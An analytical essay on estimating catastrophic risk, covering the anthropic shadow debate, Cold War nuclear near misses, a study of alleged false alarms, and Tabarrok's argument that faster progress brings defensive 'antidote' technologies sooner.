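If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count the technologies that caused no catastrophe. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the worst dangers, using the eruption of a supervolcano as their example.

If 200 inhabited planets each have a 50 per cent chance of an eruption, and an eruption leaves survivors only one time in ten, about 100 planets will escape and about 10 of the other 100 will have survivors. Only 10 of the 110 planets still inhabited, or about 9 per cent, will then have an eruption in their past. People on those 110 planets who took 9 per cent as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows with the deadliness of the event, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should place no confidence in historical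 estimates for events certain to extinguish humanity.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), thinks this is a mistake. If survivors knew that the true chance was 50 per cent, they should expect to find few eruptions in their past. That doesn't mean survivors who find few eruptions should infer a chance of 50 per cent, because they would probably not have survived long on a planet that dangerous. Long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas argues that this evidence exactly cancels the bias.

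Suppose that people look back on ten periods and find one eruption, and let *Q* be the chance of surviving an eruption. If the chance of an eruption is 50 per cent per period, the probability of living through such a history is 0.0098 × *Q*. If the chance is 10 per cent, the probability is 0.387 × *Q*. Whatever the value of *Q*, the evidence favours 10 per cent by about 40 to 1.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. She could have seen everyone on Earth die, but she didn't, so she can estimate the risk in the ordinary way. People on Earth have the same evidence about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for them to reach a different answer just because they would not have survived to see everyone die. Thomas acknowledges that this step depends on disputed views about what people can learn from their own existence. It is still the more convincing account, because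 the opposing view requires two people who know the same history to disagree about the risk of an eruption.

This dispute has already come up over fears about particle accelerators. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that accelerators could not set off a disaster that destroyed the Earth, because more energetic cosmic rays had struck it for 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reject this reasoning, since nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had avoided this problem by using the ages of planets, and concluded that such disasters happen naturally less than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets 4.5 billion years from survival alone, and both figures are reassuring.

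The bias would matter little for nuclear war in any case, because most nuclear wars would leave somebody to record them. Suppose a nuclear war had a 55 per cent chance of happening in the past 80 years, and a 90 per cent chance of leaving survivors to record it if it did. The formula Ćirković and colleagues use then implies that survivors would underestimate the risk by only about 5 per cent, which is a much smaller problem than having so few cases.

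### How close the Cold War came

Near misses could supply some of the missing evidence. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide and reported it as a false alarm. *5 Cold War Close Calls* says this may have averted a nuclear war. The think tank Chatham House studies this incident and one from 1995, when the Russians briefly feared that a Norwegian research rocket was an attack.

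Historians disagree most about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. The Soviet Union put some of its nuclear forces on alert. After interviewing about 100 people, an advisory board to the American president concluded in 1990 that relations might have been "on a hair trigger". In *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), the journalist Fred Kaplan reported on newly declassified documents and wrote that the two sides had come closer to war than historians had known.

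The historian Simon Miles had argued the opposite in *The War Scare That Wasn't* in 2020. Using archives from across the former Soviet bloc, he found that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise was a cover for an attack and never considered striking first. Many writers had blamed the scare on a Soviet intelligence project to detect signs of a surprise attack, but Miles found that the project was barely past the planning stage in 1983. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who led the country by the time of the exercise, had said privately that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". A review for ISSF, a forum on international security, notes that Miles's footnote listing scholars who accepted the war scare runs to 33 lines.

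Miles makes a strong case about the leaders, though some Soviet records are still secret. He does less to rule out an accident further down the chain of command. According to documents released in 2021, a Soviet air commander in Eastern Europe ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Nobody knows what would have happened if an aircraft had crashed or an American general had responded with an alert of his own.

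The number of near misses therefore matters less than how close each one came to war. If there were ten and each had a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through them all was about 60 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, it was about 99 per cent. A false alarm that somebody caught can be evidence that the system nearly failed or that its checks worked. Petrov's superiors were a further check, since they would also have had to believe the alarm.

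Bostrom attributes humanity's survival so far to luck, though he acknowledges that scholars dispute how close the Cold War came to disaster. Ćirković replies in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that luck is notoriously hard to prove. He is right that nobody has proved it here, but it would be just as hard to prove that the world was safe. Critics who say people handled the danger of the Cold War well need something like a proof of safety.

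Bostrom gives a clearer example of luck. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Nine years earlier, other scientists had relied on a calculation that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. That calculation was correct, but Castle Bravo shows that experts can make serious errors in this kind of work.

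### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

People who distrust warnings often say that most past warnings were wrong. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter, Hansen and Tickner tested this claim on 88 cases that various writers had described as overreactions. They found four false alarms, which they defined as cases where a government had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the danger was not real. The counts below come from their list.

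| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that no government acted on | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four was the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu. After a soldier died of a new strain, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated, and they were more likely than others to develop a rare nerve disease. By mid-December officials had heard of 107 cases, including six deaths, and they stopped the campaign. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision to vaccinate was a mistake, given what scientists knew at the time and how many people a real epidemic could have killed.

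In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) had criticised an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He objected that its criteria labelled uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating a statistical association as proof of a cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as fact. The list does contain some odd verdicts, such as classing monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators generally consider safe, as a real risk. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

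The study's definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because it never counts a case with disputed evidence as one. Leaving out the 24 cases in the middle rows of the table, 64 remain. Of these, 6 per cent would be false alarms if all the disputed dangers turned out to be real, and 56 per cent if none did. The study is good evidence that critics have exaggerated the number of proven false alarms, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare.

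The study also does not settle whether a precaution did more good than harm. Hansen and Tickner do not count the American slowdown in building reactors as a false alarm, because accidents, waste and high costs were all real problems. They may be right, but closing a reactor can still kill more people than it saves if a coal plant replaces it, as in Germany. Hardly any of the 88 warnings were about the end of civilization. Most were about ordinary products such as hair dye, sweeteners and pesticides, so the study is weak evidence about warnings of AGI.

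### Dangers that are only late

A catastrophe may not have happened because people have permanently prevented it, because they put effort and resources into preventing it every year, or because it isn't possible yet. Its absence alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The ozone layer comes close to the first. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Production has almost stopped, and the layer is slowly recovering. Some writers mistakenly cited the ozone scare as an overreaction, which is easier to do when precautions succeed.

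Nuclear weapons are a danger that people have to keep managing. Peace depends on warning systems, inspections and leaders who don't want to die, and the danger returns if any of these goes away. If the yearly chance of nuclear war stayed at 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for 500 years would be less than 1 per cent. But if the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and halved every 20 years, the chance of never having one would be about 75 per cent. In the long run, whether the risk keeps falling matters more than how high it is today.

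Containment and limits on funding partly manage the risk from engineered pathogens, but the worst danger is mostly deferred. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons and would probably have used them. Such groups have mainly lacked skill, so their failures are poor evidence about what would happen if the work became easy. Bostrom imagines a world where five moderately skilled people could, in a year, make a germ that could kill billions. He thinks civilization would probably last no more than a few years once that became possible.

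Gene splicing in the laboratory turned out to be much less dangerous than biologists had feared, so it supports the critics' case. Nuclear weapons support it less, because we have survived them so far but they could still cause a catastrophe.

Postponing a catastrophe is still worth a great deal. People live out their lives in the meantime, and they may find a defence.

### Tabarrok's antidotes

Tabarrok thinks finding such defences is the best reason to hurry. He treats later inventions as antidotes to earlier ones. Cheap vaccines and better masks, for example, could protect people from an engineered germ as effectively as police surveillance would. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, faster progress shortens the time between the two. Letting more people invent at once also makes it more likely that the antidote comes first or at the same time.

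Suppose a danger will arrive in 40 years and its antidote in 60, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year in between. If all progress went twice as fast, the danger would arrive in 20 years and the antidote in 30.

| Pace of progress | Yearly risk during the gap | Length of the gap | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 2 per cent | 20 years | 67 per cent |
| Doubled | 2 per cent | 10 years | 82 per cent |
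| Doubled | 4 per cent | 10 years | 66 per cent |

The second row supports Tabarrok. In the third, the risk depends on how much people do rather than on how long they wait, so the advantage of speed disappears. For example, a laboratory that runs twice as many dangerous experiments a year will have about twice as many accidents.

The argument also works only if the antidote exists. Tabarrok infers that it does by assuming that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe. That assumption is about the distant future, and Bostrom suggests that nuclear weapons may be a danger with no antidote. Faster progress would only bring such a danger sooner.

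The history of nuclear weapons gives each of them some support. There is still no reliable defence against a large attack, but nuclear strategists widely believe that a later invention, the missile submarine, made war less likely. Since neither side could destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack, neither had as much reason to strike first. Bostrom points out that another invention, an easy way of tracking submarines, would have removed this safeguard.

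Tabarrok also argues that a global enforcer would raise the risk of catastrophe. States have caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world government would have to stay in power to prevent every dangerous invention, so Tabarrok expects it to crush dissent, hold back any technology that might create rivals, and build the most dangerous weapons for itself. Bostrom's own sketch includes AI surveillance of everyone and a global institution that might keep nuclear weapons. Even well-meaning rulers could lose control of such a state to a narrow group. Existing governments also often subsidize harms they could tax, such as burning fossil fuels.

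This is a strong case against a permanent enforcer with general powers. It is weaker against a narrow one, and Tabarrok accepts that a moderate increase in international policing of dangerous technologies could help. But he warns that even narrow rules can go wrong. If governments banned using lasers to enrich uranium, General Electric would obey and North Korea would not, so the ban might mostly stop peaceful uses.

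Faster progress helps least with the kind of danger Yudkowsky describes. If the first unsafe AGI would kill everyone, the antidote has to come first, and doubling the pace of everything would not change the order. To change it, somebody would have to know which work is dangerous and which is protective, then slow the first or speed up the second. Ćirković thinks researchers could learn a good deal by mapping possible technologies and their risks in advance. Tabarrok is more doubtful, because nobody working on early quantum mechanics could have foreseen where it would lead, and because research that makes AI safer overlaps with research that makes it more capable. That overlap would prevent anyone from sorting every project into one kind or the other. It is less of an obstacle to limiting the largest training runs, since researchers could still study safety with existing models.
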